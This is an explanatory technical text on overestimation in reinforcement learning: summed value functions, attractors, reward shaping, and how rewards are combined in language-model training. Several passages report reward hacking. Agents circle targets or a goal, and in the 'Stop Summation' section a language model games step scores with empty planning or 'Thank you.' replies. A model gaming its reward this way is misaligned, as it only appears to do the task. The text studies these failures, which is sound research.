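Averaging reduces errors that differ between learners. In the ten-action example, averaging four independent estimates for each action halves the standard deviation, so the expected maximum falls from 1.54 to 0.77. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) reports that the bias of Averaged Q-learning, which averages several Q-functions, is inversely proportional to their number. The bias falls more slowly in the ten-action example, where it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of estimates. Averaging does not reduce an error that the learners share, so four linear learners that each forecast 2 for the pair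 still forecast 2 on average.

If performance improves after adding a conjunctive feature, that shows only that the representation mattered, since separate features also prevented forgetting in the two rooms. The improvement is evidence of overexpectation only if the first prediction for the pair was too high.

The table gives the findings to expect if each cause acts alone. They follow from the equations and are not experimental results.

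| Measurement | Overexpectation | Maximisation bias | Interference from other inputs | Real fall in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for each part alone | Accurate, then below its reward | Often too high if its target includes a maximum | Accurate, then too high or too low | Falls to its new reward |
| First error on joint inputs | Negative, because the sum exceeds the reward | No particular sign; the bias needs no joint inputs | Any sign, or no joint inputs at all | Negative if the pair's reward fell too |
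| Average of separately trained learners | Excess and loss remain | Excess shrinks | Loss remains if all the learners share it | Fall remains |
| Conjunctive feature added | Smaller loss, and none once training mixes single and joint inputs | No consistent change | Little change, unless the feature separates the inputs that interfere | Parts still fall once they occur alone |

### A controlled test

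The test proposed earlier for deep TD networks needs more comparison groups to separate these causes. Unlike a rat, a trained network can be copied, so every group can start with exactly the same learning.

As in that test, the learner first learns A and B separately, here with an immediate reward of 1 for each. It only predicts, so no target contains a maximum over actions, and changing the policy cannot alter the values. The experimenter records the prediction for AB before training on A and B together. If the prediction does not exceed 1, the learner has not overexpected, and any later loss needs another explanation.

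The experimenter then copies the learner, including any running averages of past gradients that its training method stores, into five groups. Each group trains for 20 more steps. The last column gives the expected result for a linear learner with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Group | Further training | Reward | Forecast for A alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | AB | 1 | 0.51 |
| Parts alone | A and B as separate examples in each step | 1 each | 1 |
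| Joint without a shortfall | AB | 2 | 1 |
| Unrelated shortfall | New input Z, with a first forecast of 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Joint with a conjunctive feature | AB and a feature for the pair | 1 | 0.67 |

The main comparison is the group trained on each part alone, which corresponds to the rats that heard only the target. Putting A and B in the same training step as separate examples, and adding their losses, gives each part 20 presentations in 20 steps, as in the joint group. If the forecast for A falls equally in both groups, further training is enough to cause the drop.

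The group without a shortfall receives the same new combination, AB, but has no error to correct. With a neural network, the experimenter would set this group's reward to the network's own first forecast for AB, which may not be 2. The group with input Z starts with an error as large as the joint group's, but the error does not come from summed predictions. If this group's forecast for A falls as much as the joint group's, general forgetting could explain the whole loss.

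After training, the experimenter switches learning off and tests A and B separately, then repeats the whole procedure from many random starting networks. The repetitions matter because a network may only partly add its forecasts for A and B. If the pair AB has an overlap of two-thirds with each part and 1 with itself, the first forecast for AB is 1.33 and the forecast for A should fall by only 0.22. In a handful of runs, variation between networks could easily hide a loss that small.

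Finally, the experimenter presents A alone with its reward. In the linear joint group, the forecast is 0.51 and the reward is still 1, so the error is +0.49, which rules out a real fall in A's reward.

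## Adding value functions that were each learned for one reward term

A sum of value functions can be too high even when each function is exact. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 for speed and 2 for smoothness if it drives fast, and 3 for speed and 8 for smoothness if it drives gently. The best possible speed reward is 10 and the best possible smoothness reward is 8, which add up to 18. But the robot can't drive fast and gently at once, so the most it can earn is 12.

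This excess arises because the added predictions hold under different policies, not because the estimates are noisy, as in maximisation bias, or because the reward terms count the same thing twice.

### Why the sum is an upper bound

Let the total reward be $r = \sum_i w_i r_i$, where no weight $w_i$ is negative and all the terms share one discount factor. Write $Q_i^\pi$ for the Q-value of term $i$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $Q_i^*$ for the highest Q-value that any policy achieves for that term. For any single policy, the Q-values add exactly:

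$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_i w_i Q_i^\pi(s,a).$$

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves this from the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Now let the agent choose its policy. No policy can earn more than $Q_i^*$ on term $i$, so

$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_\pi \sum_i w_i Q_i^\pi(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i \max_\pi Q_i^\pi(s,a) = \sum_i w_i Q_i^*(s,a).$$

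The left side of the bound uses one policy for all the reward terms, while the right side uses a separate policy for each. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) lists this bound with similar results for other ways of combining rewards.

The two sides are equal when a single policy, followed from that state and action onwards, is best for every term with a positive weight. Otherwise, every policy leaves at least one of these terms below its maximum, and the others can't make up for it because they can't exceed theirs. Equality therefore holds if the terms are rescaled copies of one reward, or if the agent's later actions can influence only one of them.

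The bound can fail if a weight is negative. Suppose a robot can earn 5 for a delivery, and a second function predicts that it could cause at most 10 collisions. Subtracting the second value from the first gives −5, although the robot could earn 5 by delivering without hitting anything. A designer can avoid this by giving collisions a negative reward and a positive weight, so that the best policy for that term is to avoid them.

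### An agent that waits for ever

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) show in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* how the excess can stop an agent from doing anything useful. In their smallest example, an agent can wait, take goal 1 or take goal 2. Waiting changes nothing, and taking either goal ends the episode. Suppose each goal gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and a separate Q-function learns about each goal.

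| Action | Q-value for goal 1 | Q-value for goal 2 | Sum | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Take goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Take goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each 0.9 is correct for an agent that waits once and then takes that goal. But this agent can take only one goal, so waiting is worth 0.9. Because waiting has the highest sum, the agent waits. It then faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it waits forever and earns nothing.

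With rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, waiting has the highest sum whenever $\gamma(r_1 + r_2)$ exceeds the larger reward. For equal rewards, this happens at any discount factor above 0.5. Unequal rewards require a higher discount factor. If the goals bring 10 and 1, the sum for waiting is only 9.9 at a discount factor of 0.9, so the agent takes the larger goal. More goals make the problem worse. If the agent could take only one of ten equal goals, it would wait at any discount factor above 0.1.

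Laroche and colleagues compare this agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it is equally hungry and thirsty and can't choose between eating and drinking. The agent's problem differs in that no other action ties with waiting, so breaking ties at random won't stop it from waiting.

They call a state an *attractor* if

$$\max_a \sum_i w_i Q_i^*(s,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_i w_i \max_a Q_i^*(s,a).$$

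The left side is the highest sum among the available actions, and the right side is the sum for an extra action that would keep the agent in place and give no reward. In an attractor, the agent would choose that extra action if it were available. It may stand still or wander among several such states without ever reaching a goal.

Their second example is a small navigation task. Suppose an agent has a wall to its south and a fruit two moves away in each of the other three directions. Each fruit brings a reward of 1. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two, so the sum for that move is $\gamma + 2\gamma^3$. Bumping into the wall keeps all three fruits at the same distance and costs only a step, so its sum is $3\gamma^2$. The wall wins when

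$$3\gamma^2 > \gamma + 2\gamma^3, \quad\text{that is,}\quad (2\gamma - 1)(\gamma - 1) < 0,$$

which holds for every discount factor between 0.5 and 1.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the sum is 2.43 for the wall and 2.36 for a fruit. An agent that collected all three fruits by the shortest route would earn about 1.88 if it set off at once and 1.69 if it bumped into the wall first. Both sums are too high, and the agent wrongly chooses the wall because the wall's sum is too high by more. If both were too high by the same amount, it would head for a fruit.

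Attractors cannot occur if, for every term, no action is worse than losing one step. Laroche and colleagues suggest scheduling as an example, where each term tracks progress on one job. Navigation usually violates this condition. They prove that a discount factor of at most $1/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of actions, prevents attractors in tasks where moves are predictable, the agent can always undo them, and no reward is negative. With four directions, the limit is one third. Even without attractors, the sum can lead the agent to a suboptimal policy.

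### Attractors in Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues tested these predictions in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with 76 positions and two ghosts that move at random. At the start of a game, each of 75 positions has a 50% chance of containing a fruit. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1, and touching a ghost gives a reward of −10. A game ends when Pac-Boy has eaten all the fruit or after 300 steps.

Laroche and colleagues gave each possible fruit its own table of Q-values and used one table for both ghosts, which behave alike. Pac-Boy took the action with the highest sum over all the fruits and ghosts. When the tables assumed the best policy for each fruit or ghost separately, performance depended heavily on the discount factor. At 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It dodged the ghost perfectly, but scored barely better than a simple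 linear Q-learner. At 0.4, it headed for nearby fruit and played almost optimally. Although 0.4 is above the guaranteed limit of one third, Laroche and colleagues argue that one half is enough here, because an attractor traps Pac-Boy only if some action keeps it there.

A low discount factor makes distant rewards add almost nothing to an action's value. At 0.9, a fruit that Pac-Boy would eat on its tenth move adds 0.39 to the value of the first move, but at 0.4 it adds only 0.0003. Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards to see whether this mattered. They compared the tables at 0.4 with tables that used a discount factor of 0.9 and evaluated the actions Pac-Boy would actually take. The tables at 0.9 performed better even when their noise had 100 times the variance.

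Those tables also provide the best evidence about the cause of the attractors. Without added noise, an agent using them played almost optimally at a discount factor of 0.9, where an agent using the tables with separate policies got stuck. The game and the reward terms were also the same, and only the policy assumed in the targets differed.

Despite this problem, the sum of separate optimal values is attractive because it is easy to learn. The correct value of a set of fruits depends on the best order in which to collect them, whereas the separate values depend only on the distance to each fruit. In a supervised test on a five-by-five grid, Laroche and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples of either the true values or the separate values. The true values would have produced better play if learned perfectly, but with so few examples the networks trained on the separate values played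 better. The performance of these networks dropped sharply as the discount factor approached 1.

### What each kind of error does to the excess

In the two-goal example, waiting never corrects the sum, because the functions learn from separate errors. After the agent waits, the target for the first function is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, which it already predicts, so its error is zero. The second function's error is zero for the same reason. The sum therefore stays at 1.8 however long the agent waits. The predictions add up to too much, as in overexpectation, but no unlearning follows.

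A shared TD error would cause unlearning. Suppose both functions have learned separately, and the designer then starts training them on the error in their sum. The highest sum in the next state is 1.8, so the first target for waiting is $0.9 \times 1.8 = 1.62$. The error is $1.62 - 1.8 = -0.18$. With a learning rate of 0.1, both Q-values for waiting fall from 0.9 to 0.882, although each was correct for its own goal.

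The target here contains the same excess as the forecast, so the first error is only a tenth of the forecast, whereas the barista's was half. Each update therefore lowers the sum by 2%, and the agent needs 30 updates before it prefers a goal to waiting. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would need 342. If the agent still waits occasionally after that, the sum settles at the correct 0.9, and each function's value for waiting settles at 0.45.

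Adamczyk and colleagues also use the shared error to compute a lower bound on the true value. The bound is the sum minus the optimal value of a second task, whose reward at each step is the shared TD error with its sign reversed. In the two-goal example, waiting would earn 0.18 per step in that task, which is worth $0.18/(1-0.9) = 1.8$ if the agent waits for ever. The true value of waiting must therefore lie between 0 and 1.8. They suggest using such bounds to clip a new agent's estimates while it learns. This is safer than choosing actions from the sum, because a ceiling of 1.8 doesn't prevent an agent from learning that waiting is worth 0.9. Their method also limits how much reward an agent can lose by acting on the sum, but the limit is loose. In this example it is 16.2, while the actual loss from waiting for ever is 0.9.

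### Q-decomposition and the agent's next action

Russell and Zimdars (2003) proposed a remedy in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In their design, each reward term has its own learner, and a central arbitrator takes the action with the highest summed Q-value. They report that this leads to a globally optimal policy if the learners use *Sarsa*, but not if they use Q-learning. A Q-learning target uses the highest next Q-value for that term, whereas a Sarsa target uses the Q-value of the action that the agent takes next:

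$$r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', a').$$

The arbitrator chooses $a'$, so every learner evaluates the same policy. Each learner still has its own error, but these errors now add up to the error in the total.

In the two-goal example, suppose the learners start with the separate optimal values and switch to Sarsa. The arbitrator's next action is to wait, so each learner's target is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and each error is −0.09. With a learning rate of 0.1, the sum of their values for waiting drops below 1 after 59 updates. The arbitrator then takes a goal, say goal 1. Further trials of waiting bring the first learner's value for waiting back to 0.9 and the second's down to 0. These values also add up to 0.9, but each is correct for what the agent now does, unlike the 0.45s from the shared error.

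The second learner's value has fallen because the agent no longer takes goal 2 after waiting. In a sense this is ordinary learning, like the barista's lower forecast for a customer who really has started to tip less. But if goal 1 disappeared, the second learner would have to relearn that waiting for goal 2 is worth 0.9, which a value function optimal for goal 2 alone would already predict. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the opposite compromise, in which a designer solves each subtask alone and then combines the solutions into a rough approximation that takes little computation.

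*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) credits Russell and Zimdars with the name *illusion of control* for the mistaken assumption behind the Q-learning version. The paper shows the illusion in an agent that weighs several moral theories, each with its own Q-function. In one test, based on the trolley problem, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push a large man. With Q-learning, the agent often lied and then didn't push him. The Q-function for a theory that favours pushing gives the lie a high value because it is learned as if the push will follow, while the Q-function for a theory that forbids pushing is learned as if it won't, and so penalises only the lie. A method based on Sarsa avoided this except in rare cases, which the paper attributes to unstable training.

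Sarsa normally learns from the agent's current behaviour, including its exploratory actions. A program that learns from stored transitions can instead work out which next action has the highest sum now, and use that action in every term's target. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Russell and Zimdars' own update in this way. Laroche and colleagues call the approach *empathic planning*, and it is the one that played almost optimally in Pac-Boy at a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the targets shows why it works:

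$$\sum_i w_i\,[\,r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a')\,] = r + \gamma \max_b \sum_i w_i Q_i(s',b),$$

where $a'$ is the action with the highest sum. The right side is the Q-learning target for the total reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, prove that repeated exact updates of this kind bring the total to its optimal value.

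The convergence guarantee requires every function to have enough information to predict the agent's next action. In Pac-Boy, a fruit's table records only Pac-Boy's position and whether that fruit is still there, which isn't enough to predict when Pac-Boy will turn toward another fruit. The function has to be learned from an estimate of the next action, so it may not converge. Laroche and colleagues never saw convergence fail in their experiments. Giving every function the full state would supply the missing information, but it would remove much of the reason for splitting the task.

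Zhang and colleagues tested their method on six Atari games, with three runs per game. It matched or beat a method that chooses the next action separately for each reward term. However, their method also learns the joint distribution of future rewards, so how it chooses the next action may not explain the difference. In several games it did no better than a comparable method that learned from the total reward alone, so splitting the reward had no clear benefit there.

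### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

The competitor in those Atari tests was the *Hybrid Reward Architecture* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), a network with one output, or *head*, per reward term. Each head is trained on its own error, and the agent acts on the sum of the heads. In the original version, each head learns the optimal values for its own term, so the sum can contain the excess described above. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that acting on this sum is generally not optimal.

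They also tried training every head to evaluate a policy that picks actions at random. The heads then share a policy, so their values add exactly. In the two-goal example, each function would value waiting at about 0.43. The sum is 0.86, which is less than the value of 1 for taking a goal, so the agent takes a goal.

Values for a random policy are easy to learn because they don't change as the agent improves, and each head can be trained without information about the other heads' rewards. But these values can be badly wrong for an agent that acts sensibly. Suppose an agent on a bridge can walk on for a reward of 10 or jump off for a reward of −20. A random choice is worth −5, so with a discount factor of 0.9, stepping onto the bridge gets a value of −4.5, although it is worth 9 to an agent that then walks on. Laroche and colleagues saw a similar effect in Pac-Boy, where an agent with random-policy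 values rarely ate all the fruit because it stayed too far from the ghosts.

Van Seijen and colleagues first tested the architecture on a 10-by-10 grid with five fruits in ten possible places. They trained the same network either with a separate error for each head or with one error on the sum of the heads. Separate errors worked clearly better, and worked best with random-policy targets. However, the experiment did not test unlearning, because the network with the shared error learned from the sum from the start and never had accurate separate predictions to lose.

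In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, van Seijen and colleagues' agent scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program. The agent used values learned for a random policy and a great deal of built-in knowledge about the objects on the screen. To make it avoid ghosts, they multiplied the value of reaching a ghost's position by −1,000. The negative weight is valid because values for a fixed policy can be added with any weights. If each value function had instead been learned for its own optimal policy, the ghost function would have described an agent that hunts ghosts.

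An early version of this agent kept repeating the same bad route. Its values were for a random policy and so couldn't produce attractors, which shows that an agent can get stuck without one. Adding random values for each action during the first 50 steps solved the problem. The agent then reached about 10,000 points before getting worse, because the penalties for ghosts outweighed the few pellets left at the end of a level. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the values for scoring points, so their final agent did not use a plain sum. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a minor term with large rewards can dominate a sum even when its values are correct.

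The table shows what each approach gives for waiting in the two-goal example, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Approach | Value for goal 1 | Value for goal 2 | Sum | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors, best policy for each goal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Waits for ever |
| Shared error after separate learning | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | Takes either goal |
| Separate errors, agent's own next action | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | Takes goal 1 |
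| Separate errors, random policy | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 | Takes either goal |

The last three approaches all remove the attractor, but only the third gives both the correct total and the correct value of each term for the agent's actual behaviour.

### Recent systems that split the reward

Designers still use these methods. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines Q-decomposition with expected Sarsa, which averages the next state's Q-values, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each action. The Q-functions for all the reward terms therefore evaluate the same policy. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) also sums Q-functions, but learns them from a single team reward instead of separate reward terms.

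*Strategy Masking* (2025) learns a Q-value for each part of the reward so that a designer can leave some parts out when the agent chooses its actions. This makes it harder to choose which policy the learning targets should assume. If every Q-value is learned for the agent's full policy, the values may be wrong once the designer removes a part and the agent behaves differently. If each Q-value is learned for the policy that is best for its own part, it doesn't depend on the other parts, but the sum can be too high. The method is meant to control behaviour, so its success would not show whether the sum is accurate.

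*FAST-Q* (2025), a system that learns from recorded data, also predicts several reward measures separately. Its designers could not train it with a discount factor above 0.7, which they list as a drawback of splitting the Q-value. A higher discount factor would make an attractor more likely, but it would also make other problems more likely, since errors in bootstrapped targets last longer when later rewards count for more. FAST-Q takes the lower of two estimates to limit overestimation, but this would not remove an excess that both estimates shared. An experimenter could test whether attractors were responsible by training two versions of the system at 0.9. In the first, each term's target would use that term's own best next action. In the second, all the targets would use the action with the highest sum. If only the second version trained successfully, the conflict between policies would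 be the likely cause.

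## Overlapping reward terms and auxiliary rewards

Reward terms can overlap, so that a robot is rewarded twice for one achievement. A value function trained on both terms learns to predict their sum. This prediction is accurate because the robot does receive both rewards. It is too high only relative to the reward the designer intended, which the robot never observes. The TD error is therefore zero on average, and learning does not lower the estimate. Unlearning can begin only when the designer removes a term, phases it out or caps the total.

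### A subgoal that counts twice

Suppose the delivery robot drives from the depot to a gate and from the gate to a doorstep, where its next step is to hand over the parcel for a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the doorstep is worth 1, the gate 0.9 and the depot 0.81. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 0.9 for the step the robot takes from the gate. The gate's original value of 0.9 already came from the delivery, so the delivery now counts twice. The robot learns that the gate is worth $0.9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.8$ and the depot 1.62. These values are correct for the reward the robot gets, but they are twice what the designer intended.

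This does no harm if the robot can collect the bonus only once per delivery. If it also gets the bonus for each step it waits at the gate, waiting forever is worth $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$, and the robot never delivers the parcel. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) cite two real cases in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. An agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for getting closer to its goal, and learned to circle the goal without reaching it. An agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets, and learned to drive in circles through the same targets instead of finishing the lap.

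### Removing a term or capping the total

Suppose the robot moves on from the gate as intended, and the designer removes the bonus. If the robot stores one number for the gate, the first error is −0.9 and the number falls from 1.8 to 0.9. This is ordinary learning, because the gate now brings less reward.

The robot might instead store two numbers and add them, 0.9 for the delivery and 0.9 for the bonus. If each number is updated from its own error, the bonus number falls to 0 and the delivery number stays at 0.9. If they share an error and a learning rate, both fall to 0.45. The robot then loses half of its correct prediction about the delivery and still predicts half of a bonus that no longer exists.

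A cap is closer to the barista's situation, because each part still earns its full reward when it occurs alone. Suppose the robot earns 1 for dropping off a parcel and 1 for collecting a signature, and has learned each reward from jobs that involve only that task. A signed delivery earns 2, as the robot predicts. If the designer then caps the reward for any job at 1, the prediction for a signed delivery is too high by 1. The shared error lowers both weights to 0.5, even though an unsigned delivery still earns 1.

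### Bonuses that cancel along a path

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) describe a way to guide a learner without double counting in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds this reward to every step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The robot gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over a path of $T$ steps, the discounted total is

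$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\,\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\,] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials of all states between the first and the last cancel. For example, the first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it. If the final state has a potential of zero, the extra reward totals $-\Phi(s_0)$ whichever route the robot takes, so it cannot change which route is best.

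Suppose the gate has a potential of 0.9 and every other state has a potential of 0. The robot gains $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ when it reaches the gate and loses 0.9 when it leaves. The loss comes one step after the gain, so from the depot it is discounted to 0.81 and cancels the gain. The robot loses $0.9 - 0.81 = 0.09$ for each step it waits at the gate. The table compares the robot's prospects at the gate under each scheme.

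| Extra reward | Deliver at once | Wait for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.9 for each step taken or spent at the gate | 1.8 | 9 |
| Potential of 0.9 at the gate | 0 | −0.9 |

The potential lowers the value of both options by 0.9, so delivering is still better. Ng and his coauthors also proved that any change to the reward that doesn't take this form, other than rescaling, can make a worse policy look best in some task.

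Removing a potential-based bonus still disturbs a learned value function, but it makes the values rise. The robot has learned that the gate is worth 0, and without the shaping it is worth 0.9, so the first error there is positive. The designer can avoid relearning by adding the potential back to each value. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives these shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Q-values set by the potential. Setting the starting values this way is simpler, because it gives the same guidance and leaves no reward term to remove later.

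### Rewards learned from people's choices

Double counting can arise even if no one designs a bonus. Many systems learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. A person who prefers the clip in which the robot reaches the gate may be thinking of the delivery that comes afterwards. Marklund and colleagues analyse a common learning method that assumes people judge only the rewards inside the clip. They prove that if there are enough clips, each showing a single step from the same state, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

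Their definition of such a mixture is

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V,$$

up to rescaling and adding a constant, where $r$ is the true reward, $V$ is the value under the best policy and $\beta$ is the degree of confusion between them. They then show how little confusion it takes to ruin an agent's behaviour, using a task with three states. The agent starts in a common state that brings no reward and is hard to leave. From there it can reach a middle state that costs 1 per step, and from the middle state it can reach a goal worth a large reward, after which it returns to the common state. The agent can also stay in the middle state for as long as it likes.

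Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state on each step. One full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward for the middle state is +5 instead of −1, because people associate that state with the goal. Under the learned reward, cycling earns about 1.03 per step and staying in the middle state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

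Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, leads to this outcome if the goal's reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. Tasks are vulnerable when an agent can't return often to high-reward states but can easily stay in states that are valuable only as steps towards them.

The proof covers only this small task, and they trained no agents. Their best practical evidence comes from a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows that the learned reward was high as the agent climbed.

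The value function in such an agent may accurately predict the learned reward, so its prediction errors may not reveal the problem. Using the value function as a potential would be safer than using it as a reward. The total reward for each step becomes $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which is zero on average for the best action and negative on average for any other. This average is the action's *advantage*, or how much better the action is than what the agent could expect from that state. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that training on the exact advantage preserves the best policy, but that agents trained on an approximation of it did badly.

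### Summed step scores in language models

When a language model solves a mathematics problem in written steps, a *process reward model* can score each step. In the usual method, the value of a step is the sum of its own score and all later scores. Ten steps that score 0.9 each then add up to 9, so the language model can raise the total by writing more steps that score well. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the main reason training on such scores had often failed.

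In one example from training, the model wrote three planning steps and then six solution steps, some of them wrong. The scores from the first step onwards summed to 2.54. All three planning steps had positive totals and all six solution steps had negative ones, so training made planning more likely and solving less likely. Models trained this way learned to describe how one might solve a problem instead of doing the calculation.

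Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. Each step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. In practice, they give most of the weight to the lowest scores. In the same example, the totals for all nine steps became negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest. A minimum also keeps the value within the range of a single score, however many steps the model writes.

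They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the main results, and its last three rows are for the best saved version of each model.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5 |
| Summed step scores, after 80 training steps | About 30 |
| Minimum step score | 49.3 |
| Only a check of the final answer | 48.3 |
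| Minimum step score, with answer checks for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, even when it included the answer checks. The version it was compared with used the same scoring model, so this is good evidence that how the scores were combined mattered. But summing also produces larger totals and therefore larger updates, which may partly explain the collapse.

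Taking the minimum only delayed the problem. When the model trained on step scores alone, it began to exploit them again at training step 270. It eventually wrote replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the scoring model scores each step without information about whether another follows, so it can give a harmless remark a high score. The minimum may have contributed by favouring short replies, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

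These failures are not overexpectation, because no network in the main experiments learned to predict the summed scores. The model received the sum as its training reward, and the method compared eight answers to each question instead of using a learned prediction. The study measured benchmark accuracy and training curves, so it shows that the model lost ability after training on a sum, but not that it unlearned a correct prediction.

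### Exploration bonuses that fade

Some agents receive a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, which helps them find rewards that random actions would rarely reach. The bonus shrinks as a state becomes familiar. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) tracked a bonus for states that were new relative to all of the agent's earlier training. This bonus started high, fell quickly and then fell more slowly.

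When a bonus fades, the agent expects more reward than it gets, which is the condition for unlearning. Suppose a state brings a task reward of 1 and a bonus that was once 1, and the agent has a separate weight for each. If both weights are updated from the same error, both end at 0.5 once the bonus is gone, even though the task reward is still 1. Fading the bonus gradually makes each error smaller than removing it at once would, but the weights still change equally and end at the same values. The designer might not notice, because a training graph may show no sudden drop.

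Stored experience slows the adjustment. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that many agents store the bonus from the time they visited a state and later train on that outdated value. If the bonus on the $n$th visit is $1/\sqrt{n}$, it has fallen to 0.1 by the hundredth visit, but the 100 stored bonuses still average 0.19.

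A bonus also changes the agent's behaviour for as long as it lasts. Whitney and colleagues showed this in a 40-by-40 grid with one goal, after giving each learner 20 episodes of data from a skilled agent. A standard Q-learner soon found the best route. The same learner with an exploration bonus kept exploring even when the experimenters tested how well it could reach the goal.

Keeping separate value functions for the bonus and the task solves both problems. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) notes that an agent with two value functions can stop exploring at once by giving the bonus a weight of zero. The task values never included the bonus, so they need no correction. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies* also trains a separate policy on each. The agent combines the two policies to explore and uses only the task policy in tests. In the grid, this agent learned the task as quickly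 as the standard Q-learner while exploring far more.

When the actions are discrete, combining the policies in this way is equivalent to adding the two sets of Q-values, each divided by a constant. Each set is calculated for the best policy for its own reward, so their sum can be too high, as in the previous section. This could misdirect exploration, but it doesn't affect the task policy, which doesn't use the sum.

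Other designs separate the task reward from the bonus by training more than one policy. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021), the exploring policy learns from the task reward plus the bonus, and a second policy learns from the task reward alone. *Never Give Up* (2020) trains a family of exploring and exploiting policies that share the weights of one network. Because the weights are shared, learning about the bonus can still change the task values, even when the outputs are separate.

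Whitney and colleagues measured how well their agents performed and how much of the environment the agents visited. They did not test whether a correct prediction of the task reward got worse as the bonus faded.

### Normalising each reward separately

Language-model training often combines several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a question and adds up the rewards for each. It then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average total from that answer's total and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's totals.

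Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that adding rewards before normalising them can hide differences between answers. Suppose the model gives two answers, and each can earn two rewards of 1. If one answer earns nothing, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other earns one reward or both. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward before adding, so the advantages are −1.41 and 1.41 when the other answer earns both. It then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch to keep their size stable.

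In one experiment, three models were trained to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). The table gives their accuracy on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Model | Before training (%) | Rewards summed first (%) | Rewards normalised separately (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
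| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |

Both methods reduced the accuracy of all three models but made their answers much shorter. Accuracy fell less with GDPO, which normalises the rewards separately. The smallest model exceeded the length limit on 91.5% of these problems before training, 10.8% after training with GRPO, and 6.5% after training with GDPO.

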